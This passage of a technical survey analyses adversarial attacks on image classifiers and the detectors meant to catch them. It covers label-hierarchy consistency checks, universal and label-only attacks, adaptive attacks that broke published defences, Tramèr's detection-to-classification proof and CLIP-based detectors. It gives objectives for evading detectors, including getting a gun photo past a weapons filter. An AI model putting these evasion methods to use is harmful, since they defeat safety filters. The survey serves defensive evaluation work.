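| Projection | (−0.33, 1) | +1.33 | 0 |

The first step attacks the targets but damages the other labels just as much. The second follows the sign of u − g = (−1, 1), so it makes no progress on the targets and uses the whole budget to make the other labels safer. The projected step gains less on the targets than the first but leaves the other labels unchanged.

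In this example, the direction that attacks the targets and the direction that protects the other labels have a normalised dot product of −0.89, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. This is close to what Mahmood and Elhamifar found on OpenImages, a collection with 9,600 labels, where most of the values they measured were −0.8 or lower. Their printed definitions take both gradients from losses with the same sign, which would make the value positive when the two conflict. The figures presumably describe the two terms as they appear in the summed objective, where the target loss has a minus sign.

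The projection restricts the attacker very little, because a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels has about 600,000 values to adjust and the constraint rules out only one direction of change. But it gives the other labels only limited protection. It fixes only the total of their losses, so one label can move towards flipping while another becomes more secure. With more than two pixels, the formula also only approximates the best step that satisfies the constraint, because projecting the signs of a gradient does not generally give that step.

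Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack uses the projection only when the normalised dot product is at or below a threshold, which they set to −0.85 on OpenImages. Otherwise it scales both gradients to equal length and combines them, so that thousands of other labels don't outweigh the targets. Raising the threshold makes the attack project more often, which increased its success up to a point but also flipped more unrelated labels. For the rest of the search, they use Auto-PGD, as Melacci and colleagues did.

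### Results in 2024

The 2024 experiments used a budget of 0.01 and replaced binary relevance with ML-Decoder, a classifier designed for large vocabularies. The table gives the share of attempts that removed a single target label and left a consistent output.

| Classifier and images | One label | One label, others held | Enlarged set, projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC | 75.5% | 68.9% | 99.4% |
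| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 43.5% | 27.4% | 95.8% |
| Asymmetric loss, VOC | 52.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% |
| Asymmetric loss, NUS-WIDE | 50.0% | 35.5% | 96.1% |
| ML-Decoder, VOC | 66.2% | 50.6% | 96.2% |
| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | 56.4% | 30.4% | 84.9% |

The attack did worst on ML-Decoder with NUS-WIDE, where its rate was 84.9% with one target, 82.0% with two and 81.5% with three. With three targets, the rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across label combinations, so some combinations were much harder to remove than others.

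Unlike the full attack of 2022, this attack left some contradictions. On ML-Decoder with NUS-WIDE, it removed the target in 95.1% of attempts, and about 11% of those successes were inconsistent, probably because the constraint does not protect each label separately. On VOC with ML-GCN, it flipped 2.7% of the unrelated labels, a little under one per image, compared with 3.0% for the single-label attack meant to hold the others fixed. Most of this attack's changes to unrelated labels evidently broke no rule.

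Two other search methods were much less successful at keeping the labels consistent. An attack based on linear programming, which treats the required labels as a system of constraints, succeeded with consistent labels in only 6.7% of attempts on VOC with ML-GCN. Mahmood and Elhamifar explain that the constraints may have no common solution. A greedy method, which looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation, failed to converge on more than 90% of the images when it had to hold the other labels fixed. A defender who had tested only these two attacks could have concluded that the label check was hard to evade.

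### Why the two papers disagree about the simpler attacks

In 2022, the check flagged 95% of successful attacks against ML-GCN on VOC that changed one label and kept the others fixed. The 2024 figures imply that it flagged only 31%. For the attack that left the other labels free to change, the share fell from 72% to about 25%.

The budget rose from 0.004 in the 2022 paper to 0.01 in the 2024 paper, and Auto-PGD replaced plain PGD. In 2022 the attack picked a random label from those present in each image, which favours common labels such as "person". The 2024 figures are averages over target labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

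The larger budget probably explains part of the change for the unconstrained attack, which tends to change the parent labels too as it gets stronger. It is a poor explanation for the attack that holds the other labels fixed, because a larger budget should help that attack keep the parents on and so produce inconsistent labels more often. The choice of targets may matter more. The 2024 definition of a target also allows labels that are absent from the image. Switching on an absent "bicycle" leaves no parent without a child, so it satisfies the rule as both papers state it. The data don't show which of these differences mattered most, but the same check can look strong or weak depending on how the experimenter chooses the targets.

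### Thousands of labels

Mahmood and Elhamifar used OpenImages to compare the projection with the two versions of the attack from 2022. All three methods attacked the asymmetric-loss classifier with the same consistent target sets and a budget of 0.05. The table gives the share of attempts that removed all the targets and left a consistent output.

| Number of targets | Enlarged set only | Enlarged set, sum of losses | Enlarged set, projection |
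|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 46.6% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 19.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 80.1% | 13.1% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 8.8% | 82.0% |

Adding the losses together, which had worked well on VOC and NUS-WIDE, failed on more than nine in ten attempts with five targets. The version that ignored the other labels did about as well as the projection, except with two targets, but it flipped far more unrelated labels. With five targets, it flipped 0.88% of them, or about 84 per image, while the projection flipped 0.06%, or about six.

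Those 84 stray labels seldom caused a contradiction because the official OpenImages hierarchy covers only 600 classes. The other 9,000 or so labels have no rules, so a hierarchy check cannot detect changes in them. About half of the targets also came from outside the hierarchy. On OpenImages, it is therefore hard for the attack to control its side effects but easy for it to evade the check. VOC and NUS-WIDE provide better evidence on evasion because their trees include every label.

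### Attacks made on one classifier and used on another

All of these attackers had full access to the classifier. Mahmood and Elhamifar also applied perturbations that had worked on one classifier to others trained on VOC. The consistent attack transferred better than the simpler ones, both in removing the target and in leaving a consistent output. This fits the idea that different classifiers learn similar links between labels, so a perturbation that follows those links should transfer.

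This test, though, used perturbations scaled up to 0.1, which is ten times the budget of the main experiments and about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The result shows that attacks can transfer with a fairly large change, but not how often they would with a barely visible one. None of the classifiers had a proof of robustness like the one *PatchDEMUX* (2025) provides for multi-label classifiers against adversarial patches.

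### What if the defender uses a different graph?

The attacker in both papers knows the defender's tree exactly. An attack based on a slightly different tree could be detected. In the VOC tree, each label has only one parent, and "bus" is under "public transport", so it isn't linked to "vehicle". If a street scene contains a bicycle and a bus, an attacker using this tree will remove "vehicle" along with "bicycle". A defender whose graph also lists the bus as a vehicle would notice that "bus" is present without "vehicle".

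Mahmood and Elhamifar did not test such a mismatch. A defender would probably struggle to keep it secret, because the classifier's ordinary outputs reveal it. An attacker can submit photographs of buses and see whether the classifier usually reports "vehicle". If it does, the attacker knows that the two labels belong together.

The attack was also tested only against a yes-or-no check. The scoring method of Melacci and colleagues uses the classifier's confidence scores, so it might react to a "vehicle" score just under the cutoff when every specific vehicle scores near zero. An attacker could respond by further lowering the scores of all the labels in the set, which might need a larger perturbation. This combination of attack and check remains untested.

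### When the extra changes defeat the purpose

An attacker who wants to hide something completely can keep the labels consistent with little sacrifice. One example in the 2022 paper is a photograph of a person holding a gun. Someone trying to get this picture past a weapons filter would willingly remove the label "weapon" as well as "gun", because the more general label might also trigger the filter.

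Keeping the labels consistent makes other goals harder to achieve. For example, an attacker might want a traffic survey to undercount bicycles without changing the total number of vehicles. If a bicycle is the only vehicle in an image, removing its label consistently also means removing "vehicle", so the total drops and the survey's operators may notice. The problem is worse for general labels. To remove "vertebrate" from a farmyard photograph, the attack has to remove the labels for every sheep, cow, dog and bird in it, along with all the intermediate groups, such as "mammal".

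The search can also produce an output with no labels, which would look suspicious. This is the only output the search can reach if a photograph shows a bicycle and nothing else in the vocabulary. The hierarchy allows an empty output, but Melacci and colleagues added a rule that every image must have at least one label, which would catch it. An attacker could get around both checks by replacing the bicycle label with another object's label instead of removing it, although the published search does not look for replacements.

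Even with a consistent target set, the remaining objects may not suit the scene. Mahmood and Elhamifar distinguish their work from context-aware attacks on object detectors because those attacks rely on which labels often occur together, while theirs relies on what the labels mean. A defender could run both checks, and an attacker would then need an output that satisfies both the tree and the context model.

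Ma, Zheng and colleagues also use links between labels in *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, but to keep the perturbation small rather than to pass a consistency check.

### One pattern for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) extends the idea to chosen sets of labels. Learning a separate pattern for each set would take far too long, since even with 25 labels there are 53,130 ways to choose five targets.

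Their solution is to learn one pattern uᵢ for each label and add up the patterns for whichever labels the attacker wants to change:

$$u_\Omega = \sum_{i \in \Omega} u_i$$

The attack then clips the sum to the perturbation budget. Patterns that somebody has trained separately do not survive this addition. The training therefore exposes each pattern to random mixtures of the others:

$$\max_{U}\ \sum_{k}\ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\left[H_k(u_k + U\lambda)\; -\; \eta \sum_{q \neq k,\ \lambda_q = 0} R_q(u_k + U\lambda)\right]$$

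U holds all the patterns, and λ contains random weights between 0 and 1, many of them zero, for the other patterns in the mixture. H_k is the average loss on label k, so the first term makes the pattern for "bicycle" work whatever other patterns the attacker adds to it. R_q penalises flipping a label q whose pattern is not in the mixture, and η sets the weight of this penalty. The patterns must also be at right angles to each other.

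The next table shows fooling rates on 100 labels from OpenImages, with a budget of 0.05.

| Number of targets | Patterns trained separately, then added | Patterns trained to be added | New pattern for every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 0% | 95.2% | 96.8% |

Mahmood and Elhamifar measured only how often the targets changed and how many other labels changed with them. They did not test these patterns against a consistency check. On NUS-WIDE and MS COCO, between 3% and 10.5% of the other labels changed, which could leave many inconsistencies for a check to detect.

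*Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) acknowledges that its method treats labels as independent. Its supplement gives "Cat and Animal" as the problem case, because keeping "animal" unchanged makes it harder to remove "cat". If the attack removed "cat" but left "animal" on with no other animal label, a hierarchy check would flag the output.

An attacker could in principle combine the two methods by looking up the consistent target set and adding the patterns for all the labels in it. The results for 20 targets suggest that the size of the set would not be an obstacle. But the right set depends on the image. For example, the pattern should remove the label "vehicle" if a bicycle is the only vehicle in the street, but not if there is also a car. An attacker who fixes the pattern before seeing the scene, for example to apply it to a camera feed, will sometimes choose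 the wrong set.

The patterns transferred unevenly between classifiers. On NUS-WIDE, patterns made for the asymmetric-loss classifier removed a single target on ML-Decoder 90% of the time and five targets 75% of the time. Patterns made for ML-Decoder removed a single target on the asymmetric-loss classifier 34% of the time and five targets 0% of the time.

### An attacker who sees only the labels

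*MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for access to the classifier's scores or gradients. The attacker submits images and sees only which labels come back. The goal is to hide one label and leave all the others unchanged.

The attack starts with a large change and shrinks it:

1. The attacker's own object detector finds the object to hide, and the attack blurs that region. If other labels disappear too, it restores parts of the image or tries a different starting point.
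2. A binary search moves the blurred image towards the original for as long as the classifier keeps giving the desired labels.
3. The attack splits the changed pixel values into 1,000 groups. In each group it undoes about three quarters of the changes at random, and keeps the result if the labels are still right.
4. It divides the remaining changes into 50 groups and improves each by differential evolution, which combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. It always judges a candidate by the classifier's response to the whole image.

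With up to 10,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 66% to 91% of images across two classifiers and two editions of VOC, with 100 images from each. The best earlier method of this kind succeeded on 30% to 51%. An attempt counted as a success if the root-mean-square change was below 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Chen and colleagues did not test the attack against a consistency check either. They call it stealthy because the perturbation is small. They used the 20 original VOC labels without the parent classes, so there was no "vehicle" label to remain when the attack hid "bicycle". With the 35-label tree, hiding one label while keeping every other would often produce the contradiction that the check flags.

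The attack can target any complete list of labels, so an attacker could choose a consistent one. This might also make the first stage easier. Blurring the only bicycle in a photograph probably removes the labels "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" as well, and the attack would no longer have to restore them.

An attack that hides every label doesn't need to search the tree, because an empty output has no parent without a child and so passes a hierarchy check. *A comprehensive transplanting of black box adversarial attacks* (2025) adapted existing single-label attacks to multi-label classifiers. Most of the adapted attacks hid all the labels more than 60% of the time on ML-GCN and more than 30% on ML-LIW, the second classifier in the MLA-CoE tests.

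## How hard detection is in general, from 2020

Several of the checks described so far failed once somebody tried a better attack than their designers had. Defences that do not use output structure have failed in the same way. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, including the speech detector, and broke all thirteen. Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten detectors in 2017, but hardly any designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks then, whereas nearly all did by 2020.

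Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences in advance to cover a variety of ideas and reported on every one. Most gave no lasting protection, and their accuracy under attack fell to that of an ordinary baseline model.

### Why the designers' own tests fell short

The thirteen attacks used only known techniques, so the defences' designers could have found them. Many designers had instead reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier papers that broke defences, because these described the successful attack but not the failed attempts before it. They therefore describe their own attempts in order. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed where the defence might be weak, wrote a loss aimed at that weakness and minimised it. If the attack failed, they used the failure to improve their guess.

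They group what they learned into six lessons. The last column counts the defences that illustrate each one.

| Lesson | Mistake it avoids | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence | Leaving out a step such as preprocessing, or adding loss terms that aren't needed | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter | Attacking every component when one or two decide the result | 6 |
| Choose an easier objective | Keeping an awkward goal when another would also count as success | 6 |
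| Check that the loss measures success | Minimising something that can be low when the attack has failed | 5 |
| Try other search methods | Stopping too early, or relying on gradients that are useless | 5 |
| Train against a strong attack | Combining a defence with robust training that uses a weak attack | 3 |

The speech detector illustrates four of the six, which no other defence exceeds.

The third lesson matters most for detectors. An attacker can choose an ordinary image from another class and alter the attacked image so that its internal features match those of the ordinary one. A detector that examines those features then receives roughly what an ordinary image would produce. ADC's last step works similarly, by aiming for a fixed set of normal-looking context profiles.

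The fourth lesson is that an attack's loss function can favour failed attacks over successful ones. Suppose an attack succeeds if both c, the correct class's lead over the target class, and g, the detector's score, are negative. Image A has c = 1 and g = −5, so the model still gives the correct answer. Image B has c = −1 and g = −1, so the attack has succeeded. Minimising c + g favours A, whose total is −4, over B, whose total is −2, so even a perfect search would return a failed attack.

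No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The same problem has arisen with defences of language models.

Athalye and colleagues add that an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is completely specified. If the designer then repairs a weakness, the new version needs a new attack, much as a model needs fresh test data after further tuning. They also suggest scoring each image by whichever attack works best on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, the defence has failed on every image, even though each attack alone has a success rate of 50%.

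### Keeping the two goals from interfering

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the problem with image A *perturbation waste*. The attack uses so much of its allowed perturbation to push the detector's score far below the threshold that too little is left to fool the classifier. A smaller weight λ on the detector's score can help. With λ = 0.3, the totals are −0.5 for A and −1.3 for B, so the attack selects B. But the right weight differs between images and can change during a single search.

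Their first remedy has no weight. At each step, the attack works only on the goal it has not yet reached:

$$\text{descend along}\quad \begin{cases} \nabla L_f(x') & \text{if the classifier does not yet give the target class} \\ \nabla g(x') & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

L_f is the classifier's loss for the target class. This selective attack can still go back and forth, because a step that fools the classifier may raise the detector's score, and the next step may undo the first. The orthogonal version therefore removes from each gradient the part that would affect the other goal. While the classifier still resists, the attack descends along

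$$\nabla L_f - \frac{\nabla L_f \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert_2^2}\,\nabla g$$

and once the classifier gives the target class, the two gradients swap roles. A small step of this kind leaves the other loss almost unchanged. Mahmood and Elhamifar later used the same geometry to protect unrelated labels. (The formula printed in the paper, which *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats, has the projection the other way round if we read its notation in the usual way. It would only change the length of the gradient. The formula above follows the description in the text.)

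Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four previously unbroken detectors. They ran both versions of the attack on the first three, but only the orthogonal version on the fourth, because that detector processes one image per second. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives undetected success rates under the L∞ norm on a scale from 0 to 1, using the better version's result where they ran both.

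| What the detector looks for | Designers' own figure, ε = 0.01, 5% false alarms | New attack, ε = 0.01, 5% false alarms | New attack, ε = 0.031, 5% false alarms | New attack, ε = 0.031, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of decoy patterns planted in training | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Unusual activity in the network's dense layers | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
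| Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The third detector checks consistency by running a second classifier on a wavelet-transformed copy of the image and comparing the two predictions, so it resembles feature squeezing. It was the easiest of the four detectors to evade at the strictest threshold, which would flag half of all clean images.

The evidence on the fourth detector is weaker because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced its original classifier with a small neural network. They showed that the pixel statistics are easy to imitate, but not that the published system fails.

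Neither version of the attack was always better. Against the second detector at ε = 0.01, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal one 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, which fits the conclusion that no attack suits every defence.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

All these results concern particular detectors, and someone could always propose a new one. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be used to build a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2. The classifier is far too slow to use, but it needs no further training data.

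Here a detector is a classifier that can raise an alarm instead of giving a label. It is robust on an input x with correct label y if two conditions hold:

- **(a)** The detector accepts x itself and labels it y.
- **(b)** For every input within distance ε of x, the detector either gives the label y or raises an alarm.

The first condition excludes a detector that raises an alarm at everything. Now suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, at a distance of at most ε/2. The new classifier receives only x̂ and does the following:

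1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input. If there is none, return a random label.

The classifier always returns y, for these reasons:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is y by (b), because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector raises an alarm, the search must find something. The original x is within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it by (a).
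3. The search may find some other accepted input x′. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so (b) applies to x′ as well, and its label is y.

The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at ε. If the detector is robust at ε on 90% of inputs, the classifier is robust at ε/2 on at least 90%. The classifier's accuracy on clean inputs is at least as high as the detector's, because it copies the detector's label whenever the detector raises no alarm.

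An example with images on a line shows why the distance halves. A photograph of a cat is at 0, and ε is 8. The detector labels inputs from −2 to 2 "cat" and rejects all others between −8 and 8. At 9 there is an accepted photograph of a dog. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, and every accepted input there is a cat. If the attacker moves it to 6, the search covers 2 to 10, which includes both an accepted cat at 2 and the dog at 9. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

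The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual norms do, but the size of a sticker does not. For example, two small stickers can change the left and right sides of an image, but no single small sticker can change both. Tramèr therefore leaves attacks with stickers and patches as an open problem. The proof also assumes that the detector makes no random choices, though Tramèr notes that it extends easily to detectors that do.

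The reverse also holds, provided there is a midpoint between the original input and the attacked one. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that raises an alarm whenever some input within ε/2 gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε, to x̂, and the detector accepts the result. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. It has the same label as x̂, since there was no alarm, and that label is correct, since the classifier is robust around x. Tramèr states this result for any metric, but some metrics don't guarantee a midpoint. If distance is the number of changed words in a text and ε is 1, there is nothing halfway between two texts that differ in one word, so the proof fails. For real-valued images under the usual norms, the midpoint always exists.

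### What this implied for published detectors

It is surprising that the detector would provide a definite recipe for a robust classifier. The existence of such a classifier would be less surprising, since people easily recognise slightly altered images. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data kept about 79% accuracy at 4/255. If a detector protected 90% of images at 8/255, as claimed, it could be turned into a slow classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, which would be a major advance.

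This is a reason for suspicion only if unlimited computing time does not make robustness much easier. Tramèr offers some evidence for that, but no proof. Models trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images and still do much worse on new ones, which suggests they lack data rather than computation. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only when classifying images, not during training.

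Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. For those that reported only error rates, the share of protected images is at least

$$1 - (\text{false alarm rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{error rate on clean images})$$

The claims made for 12 detectors implied classifiers better than any known at the time. Feature squeezing's results implied an accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet under an L2 budget of 0.5, where the best classifier in the comparison reached 54%. Results for a detector by Miller and colleagues (2019) implied 75% on CIFAR-10 at a budget where the best classifier reached 30%. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had tested their detector with an adaptive attack, and their results implied 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier. On MNIST, their budget was larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker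 could have turned one digit into another, so the attack in their test must have been weak.

Tramèr treats detection rates against fixed attacks as if they were claims about every attack. Some designers may not have intended such a broad claim, but a reader who relies on the detector needs it to be true.

The test can expose implausible claims, but passing it doesn't show that a claim is true. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019) presented a detector whose claimed performance implied a robust accuracy of only 66% at 4/255. This passed the test because it was well below the best classifier's 79%, yet the detector was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

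Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees closely match the theory. One certified classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for perturbations of up to 4/255, and the certified detector it was compared with protected 37% at up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### When the output has many parts

The proof treats the label y as a single object, so it also covers a structured output if "correct" means the whole output is right. A consistency check that is robust at ε then implies that a slow model exists whose whole output is right at ε/2. This holds whether the check compares patches, frames or several models, as long as they all work from the same input.

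This version rarely applies to large outputs, because few of them are entirely right even without an attack. If a classifier gets each of 35 labels right 99% of the time, independently, it gets all 35 right only 70% of the time. A segmentation network almost never labels every pixel of a photograph correctly, so condition (a) fails for almost every image.

The proof works just as well with a looser standard. Let C(x) be the set of all outputs that count as acceptable for the original input x. Replace "the label y" with "an output in C(x)" in both conditions, and each step still holds, because no step requires the acceptable output to be unique. C(x) could contain every label map with at least 95% of its pixels right, or every label set in which "bicycle" is right. The cyclist's photograph from the beginning shows how much depends on this choice:

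| What counts as acceptable | What the slow model guarantees at ε/2 |
|---|---|
| All four labels are right | "Person", "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" are all on |
| "Bicycle" is right | "Bicycle" is on, but "person" may be missing |
| No vehicle without a kind | The output obeys that rule, but may be "person" alone |

The second row covers an attack on one part. A check that reliably caught every attempt to hide a bicycle would provide a slow bicycle classifier that is robust at half the budget, which would be a strong claim. The third row is easy to satisfy. Any system that rejects forbidden outputs satisfies it at every budget, and the slow model it provides merely obeys the rule. Tramèr's result is therefore consistent with the fact that no attacker can get a forbidden output past a rule check, and detection becomes difficult only when the defender wants the accepted output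 to be true.

The patch check for segmentation is an intermediate case. Its AUC stayed close to 1.00 when Xiao and colleagues tried to make the network output an entirely false label map, such as a picture of Hello Kitty. If the check worked that well against every attack, Tramèr's argument would imply that some slow network could not be made to output Hello Kitty with half the perturbation. That is a much weaker property than producing an accurate map under attack, so the argument casts little doubt on the result. The same AUC against attempts to erase pedestrians would be far more surprising, but there the check did little better than guessing, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it.

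The reverse construction loses some accuracy when the standard allows some error. Suppose a segmentation model gets at most 2% of pixels wrong anywhere within ε/2 of x. Its outputs there can differ by up to 4%, so the detector should raise an alarm only at differences above 4%. An accepted output at distance ε can then differ by up to 4% from the output at the midpoint, which may be 2% wrong. Accepted outputs can therefore have up to 6% of pixels wrong, three times the model's maximum error within ε/2.

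### CLIP-based detectors tested only against attacks that ignore them

Many detectors published in 2026 build on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) compare each image with ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They combine the ten similarities into one score, using 200 clean images to set the weights. The detector needs no access to the classifier it protects.

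The detector's average AUC over seven attacks on Tiny ImageNet was between 0.85 and 0.93 for four classifiers. It was lower, between 0.63 and 0.86, for two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Krakover and colleagues found that these two attacks mostly alter the edges of objects, while the others add something closer to noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. None of the seven attacks was designed to evade the detector. CLIP is public and has usable gradients, so an attacker could add the detector's score to the attack's loss.

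*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) has the best figures of any detector in this group. It protects a CLIP classifier with three small scoring functions that read the classifier's inner layers. The system raises an alarm only if the average of the three scores exceeds a threshold and a separate linear classifier also flags the input. The second condition removed 62% of the false alarms that the average alone would have caused.

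Wan and Yang attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 3/255. The attack changed a correct label to a wrong one on 3,066 of them. *VoteAlign* caught all but one of these (99.97%) and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The best competing detector caught 95.56% and raised 89 false alarms. Against four other attacks, *VoteAlign* caught at least 99.48%.

With figures like these, most alarms would be real even when attacks are rare. A million images containing 1,000 attacks would produce 1,000 true alarms and about 270 false ones, so roughly four alarms in five would be real. For the detector in the earlier example, fewer than one alarm in a hundred was real.

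But Wan and Yang's attacker knows only the classifier and tries only to change its label. If the detection rate held against every perturbation of 3/255, *VoteAlign* would protect at least 61% of the photographs (3,066 of 5,000). Tramèr's construction would then turn it into a slow classifier with 61% accuracy at 1.5/255. The robustly trained ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 55% against smaller perturbations of 1/255, while *VoteAlign* adds a few small components to an undefended classifier. It seems much more likely that an adaptive attack would succeed than that the detection rate would hold, especially as an attacker can compute gradients through every component.

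Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to attacks aimed at the classifier. They also prove a bound on the false alarm rate that doesn't depend on the attacker and holds for new images of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. Their bound on the detection rate does depend on the attacker, because it relies on a sample of attacks.

### Response profiles under attack

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also use a CLIP-style model, but they compare each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. They summarise the similarities in 43 numbers, which a small network uses to classify the image as clean or attacked. Two of the numbers measure how much the model's response changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. Adding this consistency measure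 to the basic similarity statistics raised the AUC from 0.947 to 0.978, more than any other group of features they added.

The detector's AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 against attacks that did not target it and were included in its training. When the attacks also targeted the detector, its average AUC fell to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another collection of photographs. Four detectors based on distances between internal features scored between 0.65 and 0.75 against attacks that targeted them.

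Vashagh and Razavi-Far give neither a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate nor a fooling rate for these attacks, and describe them only as including "detector-aware optimization". If that optimization seldom found inputs that both fooled the model and evaded the detector, the AUC could be too high.

### An adaptive attack that worked against itself

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, report both rates for a simpler check, the Decision Consistency Framework. It makes six slightly altered copies of an image by rotating it 2 degrees, brightening it, adding noise, raising the contrast, blurring it and compressing it. If S is the share of copies that keep the original label and D is the average change in confidence, the score is

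$$\text{consistency} = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

An image whose label survives in five of the six copies, with an average change in confidence of 0.1, scores 0.87.

Against plain PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.83 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. Kalita and Singh also prove that an alteration can change the label only if the top class's lead is at most √2 times the size of the change in the class scores. If an alteration shifts the scores by no more than 3, it can't change the label when the lead is above 4.2. An attacker can therefore keep the label stable by giving the wrong class a large lead, provided that this doesn't also make alterations shift the scores more.

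Their adaptive attack tries to fool the model and remain stable at once:

$$\text{maximise}\quad L(x', y) - \frac{\lambda}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left[L\left(T_k x',\, \hat{y}(x')\right) + \left|c(T_k x') - c(x')\right|\right]$$

L is the classification loss, y is the correct label, ŷ(x′) is the label the model currently gives, T_k is the k-th alteration, and c is the model's confidence.

| Budget | Weight λ | Fooling rate | AUC of the check |
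|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacked image can fool the model or stay stable, but rarely both. In the bottom row for each budget, the attack seems to have wasted perturbation on making images far more stable than evasion requires. An AUC of 0.05 means that the attacked images were much more stable than clean ones. The model still classified nearly all of them correctly.

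The objective probably causes this. At the start of the search, the model still gives the correct label, so ŷ(x′) is y. The altered copies get nearly the same scores as the image, so the two classification losses add up to roughly (1 − λ)L(x′, y). They nearly cancel when λ = 1, but when λ = 5 the sum is about −4L(x′, y), and the attack makes the image *easier* to classify correctly. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a wrong label in advance and pushing both the image and its copies towards it. Tramèr and colleagues did the same with the speech detector when they took the opening words from the planted phrase instead of the current transcript. Kalita and Singh did not test a stronger objective, and they do not claim that the check is robust.

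### A detector trained on adaptive attacks

A designer can train the detector on attacks aimed at it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* describes this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a similar method for a check that compares two models. A fixed classifier gives the label, and a second network, the verifier, gives its own probability for that label. If the classifier's label is "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 3%, the suspicion score is 0.97.

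The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, it learns to correctly label images altered by an attack. The attack alters each image to fool the classifier, mislead the current verifier and resemble the false class in the classifier's inner layers. The "signatures" in the paper's subtitle are the typical patterns of each class in those layers.

The next table shows attacks aimed at both networks. The L∞ budget was 8/255 and the L2 budget was 3.0. Bypass rates were measured at a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean images.

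| Images | Caught at 1% false alarms, L∞ | Bypass rate, L∞ | Bypass rate, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 29% | 51% | 38% |

Four other detectors, each facing an L∞ attack on its own score, had bypass rates between 97% and 100%. The verifier therefore improves on them, but nearly all attempts fooled the classifier, and more than half of those also got past the verifier.

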